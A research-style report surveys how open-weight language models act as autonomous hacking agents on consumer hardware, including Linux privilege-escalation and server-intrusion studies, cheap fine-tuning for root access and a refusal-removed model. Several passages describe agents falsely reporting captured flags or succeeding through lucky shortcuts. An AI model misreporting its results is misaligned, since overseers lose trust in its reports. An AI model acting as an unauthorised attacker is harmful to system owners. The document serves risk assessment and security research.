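# Open-weight language models as autonomous hackers on consumer hardware: what a local agent can and cannot do

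## What a local agent is and why long attacks are hard for it

A local hacking agent is a program that tries to break into computer systems, using a language model on the operator's own hardware to choose each action. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces more text. Security professionals use these agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission, and criminals can use them without permission. Most people use a language model through its developer's service, where the developer can log requests, decline them or close an account. No provider has that control over a local agent. But the agent is limited because a private machine can hold only a fairly small model, and because an attack is a long chain of actions in which one early mistake can ruin all the later ones.

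Local agents exist because some developers publish their models' weights. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine a model's output. *Open-weight models*, a tracking page from the research group Epoch AI, uses "open-weight" for models whose developers make these parameters public. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Closed models stay on their developers' servers. The most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, are usually closed.

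### The loop around the model

A model by itself cannot attack anything. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, the site where most open-weight models are shared, describes a bare model as having no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. It can write a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry out the request.

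The harness is the software that gives the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with an action. The harness performs it, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the harness reaches a limit on turns. In the glossary's shorthand, an agent is a model plus a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing an agent always tests both together. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another.

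At any turn, the agent's only information about its target is the text in the model's context window. The window's size is limited and is measured in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Tool output fills the window quickly, so on a long job the harness has to drop or summarise older text. If a password is removed in the process, the agent loses it unless the harness stored it elsewhere.

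A harness can be small. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) published a 630-line harness for research on simulated company networks and tested it with two closed models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It splits the work between a planner, which keeps the long-term record, and short-lived workers that each handle one task and report back a summary. In pilot runs, a plainer harness without that record managed an initial break-in but not a multi-stage compromise of the network. Happe and Cito describe this as an observation about one pairing of model and harness at one moment. They expect better models to need less scaffolding, but they also cite work in which an explicit harness structure helped smaller models, the kind that fit on home hardware, with tasks spanning several machines.

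### What fits on which machine

How small "small" is follows from one formula:

memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba Cloud offers as a download, has 27 billion parameters. Stored at 16 bits each, they take up 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB. Quantisation, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits, reduces this to 13.5 GB at 4 bits, with some loss of precision.

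Besides its weights, a model needs memory for the text it is handling and for the software around it. Epoch AI estimated that a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with an 8,000-token context needs 13.6 GiB for the weights, 6.6 GiB for the context and 2.0 GiB for overhead. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB, and practical 4-bit formats use slightly more than 4 bits.) The total of 22.2 GiB just fits on a gaming card sold as 24 GB. On the same assumptions, a 32 GB card can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters. Operators can exceed these limits by moving part of a model into the computer's ordinary memory, but it then runs much more slowly.

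This total is most sensitive to context length. Epoch AI estimates that 20,000 tokens of context alone take 15 GiB, at which point the 27-billion-parameter model no longer fits even the 32 GB card. For this reason, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, capped every model at roughly 8,000 tokens, which is very little for an agent that has to read tool output. Newer designs need less memory for context. Only 16 of Qwen3.6 27B's 64 layers use ordinary attention, whose memory grows with every token, according to *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 6bit*, the Hugging Face page for a quantised copy. Based on the dimensions on that page, the full window of 262,144 tokens would take about 8 GiB if each stored value takes 8 bits, which would fit a 32 GB card alongside the 4-bit weights.

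Data-centre hardware can run larger models than consumer hardware can. A single 80 GB card holds a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, with 10 GB to spare. GMI Cloud, a vendor of such cards, matches Llama 3.3 70B to a card of this size. The largest open-weight models need a server with several cards. Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56 TB download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). AMD describes running it on a server with eight 288 GiB cards.

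| Hardware tier | Graphics memory | Example | Weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer hardware | up to about 32 GB | Qwen3.6-27B | 13.5 GB at 4 bits |
| One data-centre card | 80 GB | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 GB at 8 bits |
| Server with several cards | 640 GB to about 2,500 GB for eight | Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB |

### Four stages on an imaginary server

Suppose a small travel agency has one server, which runs its website, a booking database and a file-sharing program that nobody has updated for years. An agent starts with only the server's address.

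An attack begins with reconnaissance, finding out what the machine runs. The agent gets plenty of feedback at this stage, and many services report their name and version. Most of this output is irrelevant, and the agent has to keep the one useful line until it needs it. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 200 failed runs by five penetration-testing systems, all using closed models. In 18% of the failures, the agent had lost something it had found earlier, such as a login. In another 12%, it misjudged the balance between exploring and acting, typically by gathering information it never used.

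Next the agent has to identify a vulnerability, which on this server means matching the file-sharing program's version to a published flaw. The agent gets little feedback because no message indicates that a flaw is present. It has only the version number, perhaps an odd response, and what the model learned in training. The usual mistake is to commit to one target too soon. An agent might spend its entire run on the website's login page and never try the vulnerable file-sharing program. Deng and colleagues attribute 16% of failures to this mistake.

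Trying and revising an exploit gives the most direct feedback, but also the most ambiguous. An attempt produces an error, no response or something unexpected, and an error can mean either that the agent has the wrong flaw or that it made a small mistake in the right approach. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attack frameworks on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that needs data-centre hardware. In about 57% of the runs they sampled on tasks built around publicly catalogued flaws, the agent named the right flaw but failed to produce a working exploit. Small models make more basic mistakes. Probst and colleagues found them repeating the same few commands, requesting tools that did not exist and overlooking answers already in the output. Attempts also change the target. Happe and Cito list crashed systems, locked accounts and triggered alarms among the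 side effects, any of which can make a second attempt impossible.

Finally, the agent has to verify that the exploit worked. Test designers usually make this checkable by planting a secret text, a "flag", where only a successful intruder can read it. Outside a test, the agent relies mostly on the target's own responses. *ATOBench* (2026) points out that these responses both guide the agent's next action and support its final claim of success. It studied the effect of deceptive responses in 450 runs, arranged in 225 matched pairs, and in some cases agents kept searching without ever verifying anything.

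An agent can wrongly report success without trying to deceive anyone. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, 8 of the 13 frameworks reported a false flag at least once, for instance by mistaking similar-looking text for the real flag, and switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not fix the problem. A model that writes its own test can also be misled by the result. *PoC-Gym* (2026) documents tests that passed although the exploit had never triggered the flaw. Anthropic illustrates the difference between an agent's report and the outcome with a flight-booking agent. The agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

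The travel agency has one server, but an intruder in a company network with many servers must repeat some version of these stages on each one, using what they got from the previous machine. Deng and colleagues found that agents fail for different reasons as this chain grows. On web tasks of one to three steps, better tools would have resolved 68% of failures. On a simulated company network where success took five to ten steps, 79% of failures would have persisted even with better tools, because the agents planned badly or lost track of their own state. Even small chains are hard to complete. Peng and colleagues examined runs on tasks that required combining several flaws, and one in six completed the chain.

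### The arithmetic of a long chain

Even a small chance of failure at each step compounds over a long attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. If an agent gets past each step with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that is 95% reliable per step would therefore complete all 32 steps 19% of the time. At 98% per step it would succeed 52% of the time, and at 99%, 72% of the time.

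*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a chain an agent can finish half the time. The answer is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*), where *p* is the per-step success rate: between 13 and 14 steps at 95%, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%. Moving from 95% to 98%, a small gain on a test of single steps, makes the feasible chain about two and a half times as long. A modest improvement in small models can therefore cause a rather sudden increase in the length of the tasks they complete.

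The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that failures are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested what happens without the first two assumptions. They gave models a simple job, looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, and supplied the plan and all the facts. Qwen3-32B, which fits on a 32 GB gaming card at 4 bits, was nearly perfect on the first step, yet its chance of a flawless run fell below half within 15 turns. Accuracy per step dropped as the job went on, partly because models that saw their own earlier errors in the context made more errors. Larger models lasted longer but still showed this effect, which was largely removed when models reasoned in writing before answering. In a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 without such reasoning could not complete four steps, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed over 100.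 *LEAD* (2026) likewise reports that accuracy falls rapidly over long sequences of individually simple steps.

The missing third assumption has the opposite effect. The loop lets an agent see an error message and try again, and a "step" in AISI's network involves much more than one command. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs on that network that use up to 100 million tokens, with the harness condensing older context so they can continue. The 95% is best read as the chance that the agent eventually gets past a step, including any corrections it makes along the way.

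Results from other long tasks roughly fit the formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reanalysed results from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. A constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the data well. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so 50% becomes 25%. Ord later concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the usual curve of success against task length cannot show how the failure rate changes during a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a suitable mixture of them can give the same curve whether the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. The formula is therefore useful for understanding how errors compound, but not for predicting whether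 a particular attack will succeed.

### What retries can and cannot repair

An attacker can often try again. If each attempt has a 33% chance of success, five independent attempts all fail with probability 0.67^5, or about 14%, so at least one succeeds about 86% of the time. Retrying failed steps can help more than rerunning the whole chain. For the agent with 95% reliability per step over 32 steps, five full runs raise the chance of success from 19% to about 66%. Retrying each failed step once raises it to about 92% with far less work, provided that the agent notices the failure and the failed attempt did no damage.

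Independence between attempts is a strong condition. If an agent always succeeds on a third of servers and never on the rest, its average success rate is also 33%, but five attempts on each server still won't get it into more than that third. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Those runs were not specifically hacking attacks, but a model that lacks a piece of knowledge on one attempt will also lack it on the next.

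The agent also has to recognise which attempt worked. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured this on mathematics problems with Llama 3 8B, a model that runs easily on a gaming card. As the number of tries per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When a majority vote or a scoring model had to pick the answer, the share answered correctly rose at best from 40.50% to 41.41%.

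Suppose that half of an attacking agent's failed attempts look like successes, and that the agent stops at the first apparent success. Five attempts, each with a 33% chance of success, then produce a real break-in 49% of the time instead of 86%. If every failure looks like a success, the agent always stops after one attempt, and its chance of a break-in is only 33%. Using a stronger model doesn't necessarily solve this, since *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed check. But some hacking results are easier to confirm than the results of many other tasks, such as whether an account can open an administrator's files.

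### Open-weight, local and consumer

"Open-weight" describes how the developer released the model, "local" describes who controls the machine it runs on, and "consumer" describes how powerful that machine is. Reports of AI hacking often use the three words interchangeably.

Kimi K3 is open-weight but too large for any gaming card. A company or criminal group could run it locally on its own eight-card server, where no provider could refuse a request, but such a server is not consumer hardware. Much use of open-weight models is hosted rather than local. The newsletter Technically reports that Chinese open-weight models now account for most of the tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hosted models. A host can log or block what it serves. Qwen3.6-27B can be used either way, because Alibaba Cloud runs it as a service and also gives the weights away. Rented servers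 fall between the two, because the server's owner may never see what the model writes but can still switch the machine off.

Even careful research on local agents can rely on cloud services. Probst and colleagues wrote about local agents and ran their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on their own hardware, but they used Microsoft's cloud for the 70-billion-parameter model. They say that model can run on high-end consumer hardware, but at 4 bits its weights alone take 35 GB, more than a single 32 GB card can hold. Their improved agents, including those with small models, also depended on an OpenAI service to look up reference documents.

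## Taking full control of a Linux machine with a model that fits one gaming card

The most direct evidence on what a model can do on one gaming card comes from two 2026 studies at TU Wien, which tested small models on a single hacking task, taking full control of a Linux machine. In the first study, hints and a better harness raised the number of test scenarios that models with 7 and 8 billion parameters could solve from 1 of 12 to 8. In the second, a model with 4 billion parameters reached a 93.3% success rate without hints after further training. The task is narrow, though, and the trained model failed most of its attempts on the one kind of flaw deliberately left out of its training.

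### The task

Many servers run Linux, where an ordinary account has limited rights and the administrator account, called root, controls the whole machine. Privilege escalation means getting from an ordinary account to root. An intruder typically needs it after logging in with a phished or reused password. On the travel agency's server, the agent would already have a booking clerk's login. The test does not cover getting that login or moving on to other machines afterwards.

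Both studies use 12 scenarios from *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), by Happe, Kaplan and Cito. Each is a small Linux system with a single planted misconfiguration, such as an administrator's password in a readable file, a program with more rights than it should have, or a scheduled job that an ordinary user can alter. Happe and colleagues left out flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, because other tools already cover them and attempts to exploit them often destabilise the machine. Two professional testers considered the selection representative of typical hacking exercises, but that doesn't show it is representative of company servers. A penetration tester with seven years' experience, who had about five minutes per scenario, solved 9 of the 12, and 11 with hints.

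A program can check whether an attempt succeeded. In the second study, the flag is a random secret, new for each run and stored in a file that only root can read. This automatic check also makes the task convenient for training, because no human has to grade the practice runs.

### Small models in a better harness

Probst and colleagues cite earlier success rates of 8 to 16% for small models on these scenarios, but this doesn't match the results that Happe and colleagues published. In those results, two conventional automated tools scored 8 to 16%, while the small model, Llama 3 8B, solved none of the 12 scenarios without hints and two with them. Small models solved few scenarios by either account, and when Probst and colleagues ran three themselves, each solved one.

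They found six recurring failures in records of such runs. The small models repeated commands, requested nonexistent tools, ignored useful output, wrote long and tangled commands that failed or returned nothing, searched in no particular order, and lacked knowledge of specific techniques even when the researchers asked about them directly. Happe and colleagues examined 720 rounds by Llama 3 8B, each consisting of one reply from the model and the action it requested. Only 30% of the replies had the required form, and software that repaired common mistakes raised this to 62%. More than half of the rounds included a search for files.

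Probst and colleagues then tested five remedies, none of which changed the models themselves. Two supplied information, one through reference documents on known techniques and the other through a checklist of common weaknesses. Two added reasoning, one by having the model think in writing before it acted and the other by having it analyse each result before choosing the next action. The fifth shortened the record by dropping old tool output. Some runs also included a one-sentence hint pointing to the relevant part of the system. Each model had three attempts of up to 40 rounds per scenario, and a scenario counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

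| Model | Where it ran | Solved alone (of 12) | With hints | With remedies | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | local machine | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | local machine | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| A 7B model with extra security training | local machine | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Microsoft's cloud | 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI's service | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
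| GPT-4o | OpenAI's service | 5 | 8 | not tested | not tested |

The small models needed both hints and remedies. Qwen2.5 7B gained nothing from hints alone. In several scenarios it found the part of the system that the hint pointed to, but it never turned this into a useful command. With both, it solved 8 scenarios (67%), as many as GPT-4o with hints. This comparison somewhat favors the small models because GPT-4o did not get the remedies. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest score, 83%, but it is too large for one gaming card.

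The scoring is also generous, because a scenario counts as solved if just one of three attempts succeeds. In one setting with three of the five remedies, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8 scenarios, which is among its best results. It solved three of those only once, and fewer than half of all its attempts in that setting succeeded.

It is also unclear how much of this help a real attacker would have. Probst and colleagues argue that the hints resemble the output of scanning tools that intruders use anyway. In an earlier, similar test by Happe and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo solved 4 scenarios without hints, 5 with hints that a model derived from a scanning tool's output, and 8 with hints written by the researchers. One of the researchers' hints gives away the flaw itself by stating that the account may use a certain program. So the 67% probably depends in part on knowledge that the scenarios' designers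 had and an intruder would not.

To separate the effects of the remedies, Probst and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, with hints, on every combination of them. Five remedies, each on or off, give 32 combinations, but only 24 are distinct because the reference documents reach the model only through the analysis step. This full-factorial design shows each remedy's effect across many settings of the others. Without the reference documents, switching on the analysis step raises the average number of solved scenarios from 4.5 to 6.6 across the eight settings of the other three remedies.

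Adding the reference documents raises the average only to 6.9, although Probst and colleagues count them among the main drivers of improvement. If this holds up, an agent could drop the OpenAI service behind the document search and run entirely offline with little loss in performance. The checklist helped even less, improving results in just one of the twelve possible comparisons. But these results come from one model with three attempts per scenario, and Probst and colleagues claim no statistical significance for the differences.

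### Is finding the flaw harder than using it?

Probst and colleagues conclude that local models were limited more by finding vulnerabilities than by exploiting them. Their main evidence is the effect of hints, which mostly tell the agent where to look and leave it to work out the attack. With the remedies in place, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each solved 2 scenarios without hints and 8 with them. Without hints, none of the small models searched files for stored passwords, a standard check for a human tester. Discovery here includes recognising a flaw once it is on the screen. In one scenario, every model listed the vulnerable program, then pursued common, harmless programs from the same list.

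I think the evidence for this is more mixed than the conclusion suggests.

The small models could do little with hints alone because, in 7 of the 12 scenarios, they located the flaw and then ignored it or failed to exploit it. In another case, Llama 3.1 8B found the right misconfiguration but left it alone because it took the word "bad" in the hint as a warning. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, found the opposite pattern with a harness that supplied much more technical information. Their agent detected the flaw in 82% of attempts and exploited it in 44%. Whether finding or exploiting a flaw is harder seems to depend on what the harness provides.

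### Training a smaller model

In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B, a model that takes up about 8 GB at 16 bits per parameter, in two stages. They first trained it on records of a larger open-weight model's successful runs. They then trained it on its own attempts to take over generated machines, using a program to check whether it had gained full control.

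Each model attempted each of the 12 scenarios ten times, for 120 runs per model, and each run counted separately. The models got no hints about individual scenarios.

| Model | Fits one gaming card | Full control within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained for the task | yes | 40.8% |
| The same model after the first stage | yes | 79.2% |
| The same model after both stages | yes | 93.3% |
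| Qwen3 14B | yes | 51.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, at 4 bits | yes | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | no | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, source of the example runs | no | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no (closed) | 100% |

The first stage added 38 percentage points and the second another 14. Within five rounds, the trained model scored 78.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 66.7%. But it had practised under the same 20-round limit that the test used, and a tight limit lowers the scores of slower models. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 52.5% to 92.5% when it had 60 rounds. A round can contain several commands, so 20 rounds allow far more than 20 actions.

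Gemma 4 31B reached 80.8% without any special training, and the untrained Qwen3 4B did far better than the larger Qwen2.5 7B had done without hints in the first study. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they used different harnesses and context limits, but it suggests that general progress in small models accounts for a good part of the improvement. In a separate check, the untrained Qwen3 4B's success rate fell from 42.1% to 21.7% when the instructions contained little more than the task, while the fully trained model stayed between 88.3% and 91.7% under all three versions of the instructions.

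The trained model runs on a gaming card, but training it took about 13 hours on four data-centre cards. Normann and colleagues put the training cost at $121, excluding the collection of examples, the tuning and the tests. They estimate that each successful run costs about 0.2 cents on a gaming card, compared with 17.6 cents with Claude Opus 4.7.

A model trained on the test scenarios could score well by repeating what had worked. To prevent this, Normann and colleagues varied the names, passwords and file locations on the practice machines, excluded the values used in the test, and rejected any training example that contained one. They chose between versions of the model using a separate set of generated machines. These precautions cover only the added training. The scenarios were already public when Qwen3 4B's developers trained the original model, so its training data may have included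 them.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that an automatic check of the final result doesn't examine how the agent reached it, so a lucky shortcut can become a training example. Normann and colleagues saw a related problem during practice, when some versions of their agent tried familiar attacks before finding any evidence for them. With long practice, success on unseen machines fell while success on the practice machines stayed high.

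### Familiar and unfamiliar flaws

The model was trained on the same families of flaws as ten of the 12 scenarios, though with different details, and it solved those ten in all 100 runs. It also solved all ten runs of an eleventh scenario, which had no close counterpart in training but which the model could already solve before this training. The twelfth involves escaping from a container, an isolated environment inside a machine. Normann and colleagues had withheld that whole family from training, and the model succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, or only 3 with three times as many rounds. In the failed runs it identified the opportunity and usually gained full control inside a container, but it could not extend that control to the machine itself. Gemma 4 31B, with no special training, solved the same scenario every time.

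The 93.3% therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. If a share *f* of machines has familiar flaws, and the model succeeds on all of those and on 20% of the rest, its overall success rate is:

*f* + 0.2 × (1 − *f*)

At these rates, the overall success rate is 93.3% when 11 of 12 scenarios are familiar and 60% when half are. The 20% success rate on the unfamiliar scenario is very uncertain, since ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%, and other unfamiliar flaws could be easier or harder. Every test machine had a flaw to find, so Normann and colleagues did not measure how often the agent would report a false vulnerability, or fail to stop, on a machine without one.

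Small models trained for broader hacking skill have scored much lower. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on successful solutions to varied hacking puzzles. Scores rose by at most 9.9 percentage points, and the best 32-billion-parameter model solved 31.9%. *CTO* (2026) describes a model of about 4 billion parameters trained on many security tasks. It solved 21.1% of the subtasks in Cybench, a set of professional-level puzzles, up from 7.6% before training. These tests are harder than the 12 scenarios, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that a small model can become a reliable all-round hacker as easily as it learned privilege escalation.

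Larger models can gain more from broad training. In *CyberFactory* (2026), specialised training raised a 397-billion-parameter model's score on a wide-ranging vulnerability benchmark from 29.6% to 58.1%, but that model needs data-centre hardware.

Adding narrow skills may still take little computing wherever a program can check the result. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an agent's score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting score, using eight hours of computing on a data-centre card. Normann and colleagues expect their approach to extend to other checkable tasks, such as reproducing software crashes.

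This kind of practice is harder for a whole attack, which researchers test in cyber ranges (simulated networks built for attacks from start to finish). A check at the end does little to show which of the many earlier steps went wrong. Even for privilege escalation on a single machine, Normann and colleagues had no reliable automatic check of partial progress.

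## Breaking into a single server from its address alone: 19 models on 300 targets

The agents in the TU Wien studies started with an account on the machine, but an outside attacker has to get in first. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested that step with 19 models, 11 of them open-weight. Each agent knew only a server's address and had to gain the ability to run commands on it. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%. Qwen3-32B, the only model that could fit on a gaming card, broke into 23% of the servers. The agents had a library of ready-made exploits and didn't have to find unknown flaws, so much of the task was recognising a vulnerable service and choosing the right exploit for it.

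### The test

Luo and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, chose 30 vulnerabilities published between 2015 and 2025 that each let an outsider run commands on a machine over the network. They built ten servers around each vulnerability, 300 in all. Half of the servers also ran one service with no known flaw, and the other half ran three, drawn from 14 common ones such as databases and mail programs. The travel agency's server likewise has a website and a booking database that distract from its outdated file-sharing program.

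The deliberately plain harness kept a summary of earlier steps and offered standard tools for scanning a machine, identifying web software and launching known exploits, but no hints about the target. An attempt ended after 40 minutes or 40 steps, and it succeeded if the agent held a live connection through which it could run commands. Each model had three attempts per server and needed only one success, which raises the scores. If attempts were independent, a score of 29% would mean a success rate of about 11% per attempt.

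| Open-weight model | Released | One added service | Three added services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | September 2025 | 46.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | 27.3% | 24.0% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | December 2025 | 27.3% | 28.0% |
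| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 12.0% | 10.7% |

The closed models Gemini 3 Pro Preview (69.3% and 68.7%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (68.0% and 66.0%) scored highest. Kimi K2 Thinking came third, ahead of the closed GPT-5.2.

Qwen3-32B did better than two older models more than twice its size, and it broke into 70 of the 300 servers, the same number as Qwen3-235B. Its score fell by 12 percentage points when the servers had three added services, the largest drop of the 19 models. Some of that drop may be chance, because the 150 servers in each half contain only 30 different flaws, and a model that can exploit a flaw on one server can often exploit it on the other four that share it. The 95% confidence interval around its 29.3% score without the added services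 would be about 23% to 37% if all 150 results were independent, but about 16% to 47% if the five servers for each flaw always gave the same result.

None of these tests ran on consumer hardware. Luo and colleagues ran the open-weight models they hosted themselves on a server with eight H100 data-centre cards. On a gaming card, Qwen3-32B would probably complete fewer steps in 40 minutes. The model would also have less memory for context, and some runs in the study ended early because a tool's output was longer than the model's context window.

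For most models the extra services made little difference. The average success rate fell by 2.7 percentage points, from 38.9% to 36.2%. Luo and colleagues give the difference as 7.3%, which is relative. Four models did slightly better with three added services than with one. Luo and colleagues examined two of them and attributed the reversal to luck, because wherever the model had succeeded only on the server with more services, it had done so in just one of three attempts. *Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping Fudan team, added up to seven services and also found no consistent decline. Qwen3-30B broke into 12 of 30 servers with no added services and 36 of 50 with seven, though the two groups contained different mixes of flaws.

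Luo and colleagues describe a break-in as "full control", but their check requires only that the agent can run commands, and a compromised service may have limited rights. In tests by Mai and colleagues, who recorded administrator rights separately, the small model Qwen3-4B broke into 137 of 230 servers but had administrator rights on only 58 of them. On the other 79, an attacker would still need the privilege escalation that the TU Wien studies tested. Luo and colleagues call their work a first step because it covers only initial access to a single machine, without lateral movement, and the servers had no active defences or honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to expose intruders.

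### What the exploit library contributed

Penetration testers use public libraries of working exploits, each labelled with the software it affects. An agent that has identified a program can look it up by name, choose an exploit, fill in some settings and launch it.

This is how a model can exploit a flaw published after its training ended. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose training data runs to January 2025, broke into a server without web search through a flaw published in April 2025. The scan identified the program, and the library had an entry for it. Luo and colleagues correctly describe the vulnerability as unknown to the model, but other people had already found the flaw, published it and written the exploit.

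A downloaded model's weights stay fixed, but the operator of a local agent can keep updating the library, so the model's age does little to stop it from exploiting newly published flaws. But gaps in the library limit the agent. Mai and colleagues found that the library covered only about half as many serious flaws from 2015 to 2025 as exploits posted on GitHub did. Qwen3-30B broke into 118 of 230 servers with their own collection of packaged exploits and 83 without it.

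Luo and colleagues compared language models only with one another, not with a conventional script that looks up each service it recognises and tries every matching exploit. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the models' scores, which ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, required a language model. The weakest models may have done little more than such a script would.

### Why attempts failed

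Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of failures to the tools. In some cases the tools could not identify the software behind a web page, and in others the library had no exploit for the flaw.

Another 42% came from using the tools badly. Agents scanned only part of a server, missed the vulnerable service and carried on as if the scan were complete. They searched the library in terms so narrow that nothing matched. Some picked the wrong exploit for the right program, then kept adjusting the exploit's settings instead of trying another. Others had the right exploit but configured it wrongly. In some of the remaining failures, agents spent their steps attacking secure services, which happened more often when there were three such services. In others, agents kept gathering information after they had enough.

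Luo and colleagues conclude from this that tools and their misuse, rather than reasoning ability, are the main constraint on frontier models. The 42% fits that conclusion poorly, because giving up on an exploit that keeps failing takes judgement, which better tools would not obviously supply. All 19 models also had the same tools, so gaps in the tools cannot explain why one model succeeded more than six times as often as another. Deng and colleagues attribute this kind of persistence with failing exploits to agents not keeping a running estimate of a task's difficulty, a weakness they found in agents built on different models. When they added such an estimate to an agent with good tools, the agent compromised four of the five machines in a simulated company network, while earlier systems compromised two.

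### From using an exploit to finding a flaw

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about. An N-day is a published flaw that some machines still have because nobody has installed the fix. All the flaws in Luo and colleagues' test are N-days. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*.

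Using an N-day is much harder when no ready-made exploit exists. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on part of that work. The agent received a program's source code and a description of a published flaw, and it had to produce a file that crashed the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. It succeeded in 211 of 360 runs. That total overstates the agent's ability, because two of the ten tasks accepted almost any file, even an empty one. On the four hardest tasks, the agent succeeded in 27 of 144 runs, and never with the 4 and 9 billion parameter models.

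In almost every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, the agent correctly identified the faulty part of the program within a few messages. The harder part was building the file the task required. One task needed a file whose first byte identified its format. In 13 of 36 runs, the agent never got that byte right, and all 13 failed, including one in which it submitted 243 different files with the same mistake. The program's response didn't reveal the mistake, so an agent could find it only by checking its own file.

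García-Carrasco and colleagues call their hardware a consumer card, but it has 96 GB of memory, three times as much as a 32 GB gaming card. Compressing Qwen3.5 27B to 4 bits, which makes it small enough for a gaming card, did little harm. It succeeded in 19 of 30 runs at 4 bits and in 18 at 16 bits. Speed mattered more, since none of the 23 runs that reached the two-hour limit succeeded, and a slower home machine would reach that limit more often.

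A crash also falls well short of a break-in, as Xiao and colleagues showed with closed models. They gave each model the published fixes for 18 flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code. The fixes showed the models where the flaws were. Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, produced a crash for 14 of the flaws and a working exploit for 8. Claude Opus 4.8 produced crashes for 11 and exploits for only 2.

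Finding a zero-day means working without a description, a fix or any guarantee that a flaw exists. Anthropic tested this by running models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused well over a hundred basic crashes but did not take complete control of any target.

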